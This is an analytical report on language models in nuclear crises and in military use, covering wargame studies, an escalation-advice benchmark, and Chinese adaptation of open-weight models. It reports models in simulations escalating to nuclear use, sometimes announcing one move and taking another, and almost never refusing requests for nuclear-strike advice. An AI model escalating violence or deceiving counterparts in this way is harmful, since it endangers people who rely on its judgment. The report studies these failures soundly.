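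The Pentagon has mostly used AI outside nuclear command. Scharre and Depp write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear projects continue, such as using AI to protect nuclear forces' communications from cyberattack.

### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Researchers have mainly studied the last task in the table, advice in a crisis, by having models play games or answer questions. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran wargames among invented countries. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) lists Meta's Llama-2 Chat and earlier versions of ChatGPT and Claude as players in Stanford's games that year. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rivera's team found that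 most models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and that a few games ended in nuclear use. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China wargame without nuclear options. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, put newer models in charge of two fictional nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all closed models, played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each pair met six times, and each model played once against itself. The two states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with more nuclear weapons and the other with a larger army.

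In every turn, each model assesses the situation and predicts what the opponent will do next. It then announces an intention and chooses an action, which may differ from the announced one. Both sides choose at the same time. The 30 options range from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a number between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only written descriptions.

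The side with the higher number gains territory, and a bigger gap brings a bigger gain. A lead of five points wins the game outright. The software also simulates accidents. When a model takes a nuclear-level action, there is a 5% to 15% chance that the game replaces it with an action up to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident learns that it was accidental.

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. If neither side had won outright by then, the side holding more territory won. Nearly all of these games ended in an outright win, half of them well before the deadline.

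| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of threats against cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each percentage is a share of the 14 sides a model played, counting both sides of its game against itself. Tactical use means striking military targets with smaller nuclear weapons. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule turned a less extreme choice into all-out war.

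GPT-5.2 changed most when it faced a deadline. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use on all eight sides it played with a deadline, but on only one of the six it played without one. Payne suggests that training on human raters' preferences had made the model restrained, but that this restraint fails when defeat looks certain. He can't check this from outside OpenAI.

The deadline may not be the whole explanation, because the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. In one, hesitating meant annihilation, and in another, defeat meant prison or execution for the leaders. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadline and the scenario. He adds that in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even when survival in the scenario depended on striking first.

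After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other chose a milder action only 25% of the time. No model picked one of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was a return to the positions held before the crisis, which made up about 7% of choices.

### What the "95%" counts

The study's most quoted figure is 95%, but accounts differ on what it measures. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* gives it as the share of scenarios in which models threatened nuclear strikes. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* gives it as the share of games with at least one nuclear detonation. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* uses it for launched strikes in one sentence and for "nuclear signalling" in another. It also misattributes Gemini's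 79% rate of tactical nuclear use to GPT-5.2.

The confusion starts in the paper, where Payne uses the 95% figure for two different things. It is the share of games in which both sides sent nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert, and also the share in which at least one side reached the level that Payne labels tactical nuclear use. There were 21 games, so 95% must mean 20 in each case. In the one game without tactical use, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond signalling.

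Even the second figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne counts every game that reached 450 or more on the ladder, where 450 is tactical nuclear use. But two of the higher options, at 850 and 950, are threats against cities, so a model could pass 450 without firing anything. Claude's output described one such threat as a way of "staying below actual nuclear use". Payne mentions three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If no strike followed in any of those games, the models used nuclear weapons in 17 of the 21 games, or 81%.

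Counting whole games also makes nuclear use look more common than it was among individual players, because a game counts if either side reaches the level of tactical nuclear use (450 or more) even once in up to 40 turns. At least one side reached that level in 20 of the 21 games, while 32 of the 42 sides did (76%). All-out nuclear war happened three times, and a model deliberately chose it only once.

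### Asking eight models for advice

Jensen and colleagues tested models as advisers. Three of the seven researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, and four at Scale AI, which sells AI to the US military. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 short scenarios, with 76 on escalation and 25 each on arms control, stopping other states' nuclear programmes, and whether to seek nuclear weapons.

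In one escalation scenario, China has destroyed half of the US nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes. The model must recommend one of five responses: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike. The researchers varied which country was asking for advice and sometimes added a sentence or two to raise the pressure. This produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options randomly reordered each time.

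The main result is the nuclear-option rate, the share of answers that recommend a nuclear threat or strike. There is no correct answer to compare it with, so a high rate isn't necessarily an error. In the scenario above, many strategists might also advise a nuclear threat. The rate shows which models recommend nuclear options more often than others.

| Model | Parameters | Nuclear threat | Nuclear strike | Nuclear-option rate | Same answer in all five runs |
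|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | open | 7.7% | 0.7% | 8.3% | 49% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | open | 9.0% | 0.7% | 9.7% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | closed | 9.9% | 0% | 9.9% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 11.3% | 1.9% | 13.2% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | closed | 15.1% | under 0.01% | 15.1% | 47% |
| Qwen3 | open | 14.6% | 0.9% | 15.5% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open | 19.6% | 0.8% | 20.3% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | open | 21.9% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 31% |

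The two lowest rates and the three highest all belong to open-weight models. Open-weight models average 15.3% and closed models 12.7%, but the gap depends heavily on which models the researchers included. Without Baidu's ERNIE, the open-weight average would rise to 17.1%. The developer's nationality doesn't explain the pattern either, since GLM, DeepSeek and ERNIE are all Chinese.

The two groups differ more clearly in consistency. On average, the closed models gave the same answer in all five runs for 55% of the escalation prompts, compared with 36% for the open-weight models. DeepSeek gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same prompt in 42% of cases. ERNIE is again an exception and was slightly more consistent than Claude or GPT-5.2.

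Part of this disagreement comes from the test itself, because the researchers shuffled the options and set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to 1. A user could lower the temperature to get the same answer more often, but that answer would be no better founded. Consistent answers aren't necessarily cautious either, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also recommended nuclear strikes most often.

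The name of the country mattered more than the added pressure. Across all models, the average nuclear-option rate was 31% when the advice was for North Korea and 10% when it was for the United States. GLM's rates were 55% and 13%. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy, since some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. It may also reflect what people have written about North Korea in the models' training data. Adding pressure, through sentences that called the situation a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike, raised DeepSeek's rate by 8.3 percentage points and the rates for GPT-5.2 and GLM by about 4. The other five models showed no significant change.

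The researchers counted only six refusals in about 380,000 model responses, five from GLM and one from GPT-5.2. At least for questions of this kind, a leader seeking nuclear advice would have met no more refusals from a closed model than from a downloaded open-weight model.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Nuclear strikes make up less than 2% of the escalation answers in the benchmark, yet 95% of Payne's games reached the level of tactical nuclear use. Part of the difference is that each game involves many choices. A game lasts about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together make about 31 choices. If each choice had a 2% chance of reaching that level, independently of the others, 47% of games would reach it. A 9% chance per choice would produce the 95%.

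A large gap remains between the two studies' results, even though both tested GPT-5.2. The model recommended a nuclear strike in fewer than one in 10,000 of its benchmark answers, but reached the level of tactical nuclear use in every one of Payne's games with a deadline. In the benchmark it advised a government on a single decision, while in the games it played the leader, remembered earlier provocations and often faced certain defeat. A model's behaviour in one of these settings is therefore a poor predictor of its behaviour in the other.

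In other research that Jensen and colleagues cite, rewording the description of a military crisis, or simply running the same prompt again, changed the models' decisions. In another study they cite, some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English.

### What a simulated crisis can show about real advice

The strongest reason to doubt that Payne's results apply to real crises is that his game rewards escalation. The more violent side gains territory, and the rules for winning count territory but not deaths. Threats against cities carry their full weight only after one side has used a nuclear weapon. An all-out attack can win the game unless the other side launches one in the same turn. The scenarios also encourage escalation. In one, players are told that backing down will cause allies to defect, and in another, that failing to act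 first means certain destruction.

Payne replies that all the models received the same background and still behaved very differently, so the setting can't have dictated their choices. GPT-5.2 playing itself stayed below nuclear use for 40 turns, while Claude playing itself reached nuclear use on turn 4. This is a good answer to the claim that the game forces every model to escalate, but the rules could still have raised the level of violence for all three, which would be enough to inflate the 95% figure.

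The models' failure to use concessions is weak evidence for the same reason. In this game, a side that makes a concession loses territory unless its opponent concedes at least as much. In a real negotiation, both sides may gain from concessions, as when each withdraws missiles that frighten the other. In the benchmark, "no escalation" is one of five possible answers, and models chose it between 32% and 58% of the time.

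A leader who consults a model also remains free to ignore it. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and he presents the games as a way to study how the models reason. Testing whether their advice helps would require a controlled trial like the one in biology, with experienced officials as participants. Neither study ran such a trial. Jensen and colleagues' list of future work includes a set of expert answers and experiments in which people and models work together.

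Real crises can't easily provide a human baseline. Payne points out that no crisis between great powers has ever ended in nuclear use, which may be because leaders share a deep aversion to these weapons or because they have been lucky. Nobody knows how often human leaders would use nuclear weapons in 21 comparable crises, so nobody can say how far the models' rate is from theirs. The simulations are more useful for finding faults, such as advice that changes when someone adds a deadline or repeats the question. An adviser should know about such faults before relying on a model.

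### Models as a guide to escalation

Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, argues for using such models anyway. He directs a national security centre at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank. He would keep every decision to use nuclear weapons with humans, but wants the Pentagon to use language models to work out how an opponent might react to an attack. War planners already have to guess how far they can push China with conventional weapons before it responds with nuclear ones. He thinks it would be irresponsible not to use a model that could predict this better than people can.

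Peters imagines a system that holds profiles of Chinese leaders, their aims, and the forces on each side. If asked how China would respond to a conventional attack on a naval base on Hainan, it might give a 68% chance of large conventional strikes on US bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on the US base in Guam, and a 2% chance of a nuclear strike on Hawaii. Peters made up these numbers to illustrate the idea, and commanders would treat such estimates as one input among several.

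His argument depends on the model predicting better than humans, which is hard to establish for events this rare. Suppose the true chance of a nuclear response is 2%, not 12%. If the United States destroys the base and China doesn't use nuclear weapons, that result hardly helps to tell which estimate was right, because it was 98% likely under one and 88% likely under the other.

The numbers may also not show how likely a nuclear response is. If a staff asks a model the same question 100 times and 12 of the answers predict that China would respond with nuclear weapons, the staff has measured only how often the model gives that answer. China's government could still be certain to respond that way, or certain not to. In the benchmark, models gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 24% of the escalation prompts. This variation reflects the model's wording, training and random choices as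 well as any real uncertainty about the crisis.

Payne's games contain a limited test of prediction. The models' forecasts came within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 51% to 66% of the time. But all eleven conventional options lie between 3 and 100 on the ladder, so a forecast of 50 would count as correct whichever of them the opponent chose. A useful baseline would be a rule that predicts the opponent will repeat its last move.

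The forecasts also failed when the stakes were high. In one game, Claude was close to victory on the second-to-last turn and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude predicted that GPT-5.2 would carry out a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won. For each model, between 6% and 11% of forecasts were at least 200 points too low. In a real crisis, such an error could persuade a leader that one more attack was safe.

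Models could still help planners without giving probabilities. A staff officer could ask one to list Chinese reactions that the plan overlooks, or to argue that an attack meant to be limited would look like the start of a nuclear war. Staff can judge each suggestion, and a bad one does little harm if they reject it. Payne also sees a use for models in running thousands of games to explore how crises unfold, once researchers know where the models' reasoning resembles human reasoning and where it differs.

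### False confidence from the systems nearby

A language model could also influence a nuclear decision without anyone asking it for nuclear advice. In an article for the Arms Control Association, John Shanahan, a retired US lieutenant general, describes a web of systems too large for any simulation to capture. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command and communications, and many ordinary sensors and networks feed into them. A chatbot's mistake could spread through these systems, much as the false report about a Chinese ship's cargo spread through the US military in 2026, and leaders might not know that a model was involved.

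Small errors add up as reports pass from one system to the next. Suppose an assessment draws on five summaries, and each has a 2% chance of containing a serious mistake. If the mistakes are independent, about one assessment in ten will include at least one. People often catch mistakes by comparing sources, but this works poorly if the same model wrote all five summaries and misunderstood the same term each time, because their agreement may look like strong confirmation.

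An opponent could also exploit this. Shanahan warns of faked recordings of leaders and of disinformation written by language models and tailored to disrupt a country's warning indicators or internal military messages. Stress and short deadlines make people more likely to trust a machine, so the danger would be greatest in a crisis.

He considers even the most advanced language models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. He wrote this in September 2025, and models have improved since. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but that could lead people to check their output less. His main remedy, which doesn't depend on how good the models are, is for staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, so that leaders know what they are relying on and can ask to see the sources.

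Shanahan expects AI to be valuable for nuclear weapon safety and security, and he notes that many experts see possible benefits for early warning and for monitoring arms control. A system that correctly identified a false alarm could prevent a war. That benefit would come mainly from better sensors and software that interprets their signals, though a language model might help by quickly finding records of similar false alarms.

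### Finding the weapons that are meant to survive

The gravest effect of AI on nuclear stability may come from systems that locate nuclear weapons. States deter a surprise attack by keeping a second-strike force, weapons they expect to survive the attack and use in reply. They put missiles on trucks that keep moving or on submarines that stay hidden. An opponent that could track all of them might be tempted to strike first, and their owner might feel pressed to fire before losing them.

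Finding a mobile launcher faster in satellite images greatly reduces the area where it could be when a missile arrives. Suppose the launcher travels at 40 km an hour, analysts need an hour to find it in an image, and a missile needs 30 minutes to reach it. The launcher could then be anywhere within 60 km of where it was photographed, an area of about 11,300 square km. If software finds it in five minutes, the radius falls to about 23 km and the area to 1,700 square km. Roads and hills would shrink both areas. But faster analysis doesn't shorten the missile's flight, and the next satellite may not pass overhead for hours.

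Image recognition would handle most of this work, and other specialised software would search sonar recordings for submarines. A language model could usefully translate intercepted conversations, connect scattered reports about a launcher's unit, or help engineers write the detection software. But it couldn't replace good sonar, which a navy would still need to find submarines.

An attacker would need to find nearly all of an opponent's nuclear weapons at once. If a state had 60 mobile launchers and an attacker had a 90% chance of destroying each one, six would survive on average. The chance of destroying all 60 would be about 0.2% if each attack succeeded or failed independently. Even with a 98% chance against each launcher, the attacker would miss at least one about 70% of the time. The chance of destroying them all would be higher if a single breakthrough, such as access to the launchers'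 communications, exposed them all together. A state with only one missile submarine at sea also lacks the protection that having many launchers provides.

The state hiding its launchers can also adapt. Burdette and colleagues at RAND argue that hiding and deception will offset part of the gain. Their argument concerns warfare in general, but it suggests cheap countermeasures for nuclear forces too. If the state with 60 launchers adds 240 convincing decoys, the attacker has to strike 300 vehicles or work out which are real. Crews can move when no satellite is overhead, and engineers can study which features the detection software uses and disguise the trucks accordingly. Hiding submarines is a separate problem that decoys on land don't solve.

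However, hiding launchers better may not reassure a worried government. Shanahan argues that losing confidence that enough weapons would survive an attack could by itself increase the incentive to strike first. A state that believes, even wrongly, that the enemy can see its launchers might build more weapons, send its forces out earlier in a crisis or adopt launch on warning. Launch on warning would leave its leaders only minutes to judge whether an alarm was real.

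Militaries use the term "left of launch" for operations that try to stop missiles before they are fired, including sabotage, jamming, cyberattacks on control systems and strikes on launchers. Language models could contribute more to these operations than to the search for submarines, because they can read and write computer code and may help attackers find weaknesses in software. They can also help defenders find and repair the same weaknesses.

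Such an operation could be dangerous even if it worked as intended. An attacker may plan to disable only conventional missiles, but a state that finds hostile code in its missile controls can't tell whether a nuclear attack will follow. It would face a choice much like the one in the benchmark's scenario of the halved US arsenal, with less information and perhaps only minutes to decide.

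## Which militaries use openly available models, and for what?

Chinese military researchers have adapted open-weight models for experiments since at least 2024, and American companies have adapted them for US forces. The public knows much less about what troops in either country do with these models. Most available documents record what somebody studied, designed or wanted to buy, but accounts of them sometimes imply that the systems were already in service.

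### What each kind of document proves

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Its authors studied an idea or ran an experiment | Whether any armed force wanted the result |
| Patent application | Somebody designed a method and wants legal rights over it | Whether anyone built it, and whether it works |
| Tender or request for proposals | A unit wanted to buy something | Whether any company delivered it |
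| Contract | The buyer chose a supplier and agreed to pay | Whether the product worked and the unit kept using it |
| Fielded system | Units have the system and use it | Whether it makes them faster or better |

Nearly all the public evidence on China comes from the first three rows. In October 2025, Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records, but could not determine whether companies had built all the products described in them.

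The public record may also understate what China has. *The name is Bot, James Bot*, in the NZ Herald, reports that China's government has tightened control over information about what its military and intelligence agencies obtain. A secret system in daily use would leave fewer public traces than a failed experiment by researchers who wanted to publish.

### ChatBIT, the best-known case

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ChatBIT, a model that answers questions about military subjects and is intended to help analysts who work with public information. Three of the six researchers worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one at Minzu University of China, and two at institutes of the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's main research academy.

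They considered existing language models too prone to hallucination for this work, so they collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune LLaMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter open-weight model from the American company Meta.

Retraining all 13 billion parameters would take a lot of computing power. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, describes a cheaper method that Chinese researchers use on Llama, called low-rank adaptation. A language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Researchers leave a matrix *W* unchanged, train two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and add their product to it:

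new matrix = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million numbers. If *B* is 5,000 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 5,000, together they hold 80,000. The researchers then have to train only 0.3% as many numbers, which a university can afford to do.

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT's answers to military questions with those of Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot built on the same Meta model. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. Both measures count the words or short phrases an answer shares with a reference answer.

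These scores measure how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, not whether it is true. If the reference is "The brigade has 12 launchers", the false answer "The brigade has 21 launchers" shares four of the five words, or 80%. The correct answer "It fields a dozen launchers" shares only one, or 20%. ChatBIT may have scored higher because it was right more often, as Zhang and colleagues conclude, or partly because it had learned to phrase its answers like the reference.

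Cheung gives two of the researchers' examples. In one, ChatBIT described the US Army Research Laboratory's work accurately and Vicuna got it wrong. In the other, ChatBIT explained more fully than Vicuna how to measure a weapon's contribution to combat power. The researchers argued that the model was ready for military question answering, situational analysis and operational support. The examples support only the first of these uses, because a model can describe a laboratory from stable, public facts, but a battlefield situation may change within the hour.

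Cheung says ChatBIT's base model comes from Llama 2, but he cites the February 2023 paper that introduced the original LLaMA. The original fits the abstract, so the base model was more than a year old when the ChatBIT paper appeared in June 2024. Neither the abstract nor Cheung's article names a unit that has used ChatBIT. The case shows that researchers at the PLA's own academy could adapt an American model without Meta's permission, but not that the PLA gained a useful tool.

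### Other experiments with Llama

Researchers at the state-owned aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 in a simulation of air combat. Llama 2 chose the general settings for jamming an enemy radar, while programs trained by reinforcement learning adjusted the jamming from moment to moment. Cheung reports that the combination raised reward scores in the simulation by about 25% to 31%, which doesn't imply an equal rise in aircraft survival.

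Researchers at Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, explored using Llama 2 to direct computer-generated forces, the simulated troops that soldiers face in training. This could make exercises less predictable, and the model's mistakes would do little harm in a simulation. A heading in Cheung's article describes Llama-based models as "deployed" for electronic warfare, but the military work he cites there consists of studies and simulations.

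### Training on the answers of American models

Chinese military researchers have also trained models on the outputs of closed American models, a method called distillation. Reuters' *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, from July 2026, draws on more than 80 academic papers and patents. Cheung analysed over 60 of the papers for the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, and Reuters found about two dozen more cases linked to the military.

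The most detailed case concerns PLA Unit 96941, a Beijing unit that works on intelligence and cyber warfare. Its researchers wanted a model that could explain sensitive military source code, but they considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained on those summaries a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. OpenAI could block the researchers' accounts, but it could not stop them from using the summaries they had already collected.

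Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a program that classifies text for social media monitoring. The program's purpose is closer to censorship than to warfare. Anthropic told Reuters that it does not offer commercial access to Claude in China and monitors for violations of its policies.

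Two of Reuters' other examples involve image recognition. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model to run on drones, and the Academy of Military Sciences shrank a target-recognition model for simulated operations at sea. Researchers can use distillation to shrink any large model, including their own, so its use in a military paper doesn't show that the researchers copied an American chatbot.

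The researchers' gains are also limited. A model trained on GPT-3.5's summaries of code may get good at summarising code, but it does not acquire the rest of GPT-3.5's abilities. By 2026, both GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were well behind the best models. Cheung thinks the researchers are trying to capture Western models' reasoning steps as well as their answers. That would be a larger gain if it worked, because a model that has learned a method can apply it to questions the Western model never answered.

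The PLA has also begun to worry that outsiders could copy its own systems. In January 2026, researchers at the Army Engineering University proposed ways to disguise the information in a model's answers that would help someone copy the model.

### Patents for intelligence work

Patent applications give a better idea of what military institutes want to build. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), written for the cybersecurity company Recorded Future, examines these applications along with procurement records and contractors' websites. It does not assess whether the technical claims are true, and it warns that companies selling these tools have reason to exaggerate.

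Norinco's research academy filed the most ambitious patent application in October 2024 and received the patent in May 2025. Its inventors start with a military model based on ChatGLM, an open-weight model family from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. They propose to fine-tune it on public information, agents' reports, intercepted signals, satellite images and technical data about weapons. Military specialists would check the training examples and add to them. With each request, the model would also receive the latest intelligence from a separate collection updated in real time.

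The user would then fill in a template with five parts: the model's role, its task, the context, the input data and the required type of output. One template assigns the model the role of policymaker, commander or adviser and has it draw up a plan of action from intelligence reports and warnings. Others are for identifying intelligence gaps and preparing follow-up plans for different outcomes of a battle. The inventors claim that the system could support every stage of intelligence work, but patent examiners don't test whether it would help commanders make better decisions.

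PLA institutes filed five narrower patent applications between June and December 2024. One covers turning English-language websites into Chinese news briefs. The others cover processing satellite images, summarising public information, and picking out events from text or building datasets of them. Several mention Llama, and one discusses fine-tuning through OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Haver gives no error rates for these modest tasks.

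### The move to DeepSeek

Chinese models became much more attractive to the PLA when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The first military procurement documents to mention the company appeared in February 2025. Haver found many more references to DeepSeek than to its Chinese rivals ChatGLM and Qwen. Several investigators have counted these documents, but their counts measure different things.

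| Investigator | Period | What they found | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haver | to late May 2025 | over 150 references to DeepSeek | Mentions in PLA and defence industry documents, including repeat mentions of the same document |
| Cheung and Lau | about six months to October 2025 | dozens of documents | Distinct procurement documents asking for tools based on DeepSeek |
| Reuters | 2025, to October | 12 tenders | Tenders from PLA entities that Reuters saw itself |

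As context for their own count, Cheung and Lau (2025) note in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* that the PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day. At that rate, it would post about 4.5 million in six months, so even 100 notices about DeepSeek would be one in 45,000. This share shows how small the visible part of the DeepSeek market was, but it is a poor measure of its importance, since one contract for a command system matters more than thousands for furniture.

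The three counts are also not fully independent, because Jamestown, which published Cheung and Lau's study, gave it to Reuters in advance. Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen, but it did find a dozen of its own that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen. It is therefore fairly certain that PLA units wanted DeepSeek, but the scale of their purchases remains uncertain.

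Cost and control help explain why the PLA uses DeepSeek. PLA leaders have told researchers to depend less on Western technology, and the researchers can run DeepSeek on Chinese chips made by Huawei and install it on a closed network. Cheung and Lau found that private companies, rather than the large state-owned ones, won most of the contracts for tools that use DeepSeek.

#### What the units asked for

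*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) is a broader study that started with more than 9,000 requests for proposals published by the PLA in 2023 and 2024, the two years before DeepSeek's rise. The requests concern every kind of AI, including robots and image recognition, so the total doesn't show how many involved language models. The researchers read a large part of the collection themselves but chose not to count requests by technique, because many were too vague or combined several.

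Some requests come close to predictive warfare. One was for a system to sort events by time, place and circumstances and predict "the future direction of such events". Another was for large models that could work together on news and government material in text, speech, image and video form. At least one was meant to help commanders plan a response to major international events. Probasco and colleagues also found a request for a language model to collect information about people the PLA might want to influence, and several requests for translation, including from Ukrainian.

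Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. None was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues could not link to the documents, which are no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check their interpretation. The study still shows that PLA units were spending money on forecasting and decision support.

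#### From tender to contract

Haver identified only three likely purchases or attempted purchases of generative AI for intelligence work, and fifteen more that she could not confirm. In April 2025, a military or defence industry buyer wanted a model to answer questions and write reports from internet data. In August 2024, an institute of the state shipbuilding company sought tools to prepare technical documents for use with a model, and specified an OpenAI interface.

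The third purchase got further. In November 2024, a body that probably belongs to the PLA asked for a system to search online data for early signs of infectious disease. By December it had ranked the Beijing company Zhongke Wenge first among the bidders. The system is a kind of forecasting tool, but it predicts epidemics rather than enemy attacks.

Larger contracts can be weaker evidence that a military uses language models. Cheung and Lau describe defence contracts worth tens of millions of renminbi awarded to Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company that sells computers with Huawei chips. The same server can run DeepSeek or an image-recognition program, so the purchase alone doesn't show whether the buyer uses a language model.

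### Who actually uses the models

The most direct statement from a user came in May 2025, when a senior engineer at AVIC's Shenyang aircraft design institute, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said his team was using DeepSeek and praised its potential for aeronautical research. He didn't say how much time it saved.

The strongest evidence that militaries use openly available models for intelligence work is a supplier's claim. TRS, a Beijing data company, said in its 2024 annual report that it had supplied a model for analysing public information to "multiple defense departments" and two military universities, among other customers. TRS built the model on DeepSeek's technology, so Haver concludes that the PLA is likely using DeepSeek for intelligence. TRS is a listed company and would take some risk by inventing customers in an annual report. But the universities may use the model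 for teaching or research, and a sale doesn't show that analysts trust the results.

In February 2025, Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that can carry out support tasks autonomously at 50 km an hour. According to Reuters, it was "powered by DeepSeek", but DeepSeek's role is unclear from Reuters's account of the announcement. Large language models are poorly suited to driving at that speed, which requires reacting to obstacles within a fraction of a second. DeepSeek may instead have interpreted spoken orders or planned the route.

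American officials have made broader claims. A State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, but gave no details. In a letter about exports of Nvidia chips, John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, also objected to the access that the PLA had gained through DeepSeek. According to SpaceDaily, he cited Jamestown's study of procurement documents, so his letter is not separate evidence of military use.

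### The argument inside the PLA

Chinese military researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Its supporters include groups at the National University of Defense Technology and the institute in Chengdu that designs combat aircraft. Cheung and Lau summarise papers claiming that DeepSeek takes about 40% less energy to train than models like GPT-4, and that it can run on drones because it is an eighth of GPT-4's size. Other researchers expect it to combine radar, satellite and drone data so that commanders can react faster to enemy jamming.

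Some of these claims are technically doubtful. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, so the one-to-eight ratio is based on a guess. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 would need about 335 gigabytes of memory, far more than a small drone carries. The researchers may have meant one of DeepSeek's much smaller distilled models, but the full model's test results would not apply to it.

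Critics at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy also consider R1 too large for small vehicles in the field. They prefer V3, which they describe as more compact but weaker at reasoning and prone to unstable suggestions, such as assigning targets too aggressively. However, DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and the full versions are equally large. The warning about aggressive targeting is more useful than the size comparison, because other testers could look for that fault.

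Defence institutes have also reported that DeepSeek's response times varied, that its results were hard to reproduce when the network was under strain, and that some tests used too few cases to support firm conclusions. These are ordinary engineering problems that a developer might fix, but they matter for the claims about speed because a commander can't plan around an answer that might take two seconds or two minutes.

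Even supporters want the military to test the claimed savings in time and money, and want people to keep authority over decisions. In July 2026, Chinese authors with military links wrote that China's models still served mainly auxiliary tasks and trailed foreign ones. Haver adds that a model trained to follow the Communist Party's views, or on analysts' reports that already reflect them, may give commanders answers that reflect what the Party would like to be true. Fine-tuning on more such reports would make this bias worse.

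### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, two US House committees published the results of a joint investigation begun in April. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes its subject as the use of Chinese open-weight models in American companies' products. Investigators requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Most of the inquiry therefore concerns business customers, but one annex deals with Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force, and another is classified.

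The foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee's report (2026) focuses more on what Chinese models can do than on who uses them. According to the foreword, a leading American developer tested Zhipu's newest open-weight model in September and found that it could build complete cyber exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) by itself, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far.

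An army with cyber units would clearly be interested in such a model, and the PLA can download it like anyone else. But a test by an American company shows only what the model can do, not that the PLA has used it in an operation. The foreword is also political, written by two committee chairmen who want Congress to act, and the American developer competes with Zhipu. The institute has no product to sell, so its assessment carries more weight.

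### What the models are for, and whether any use is nuclear

| Use | Examples from China | Strongest kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Disease warning; forecasts of political events | Ranked bids for the disease system; requests for the rest |
| Planning | Simulated troops; decisions for drone swarms; the claim of 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds | Papers and patents |
| Intelligence | Summaries, translation, satellite images, questions about public information | A supplier's claim of sales to the military |
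| Cyber | Summaries of military source code | A research paper from a PLA unit |
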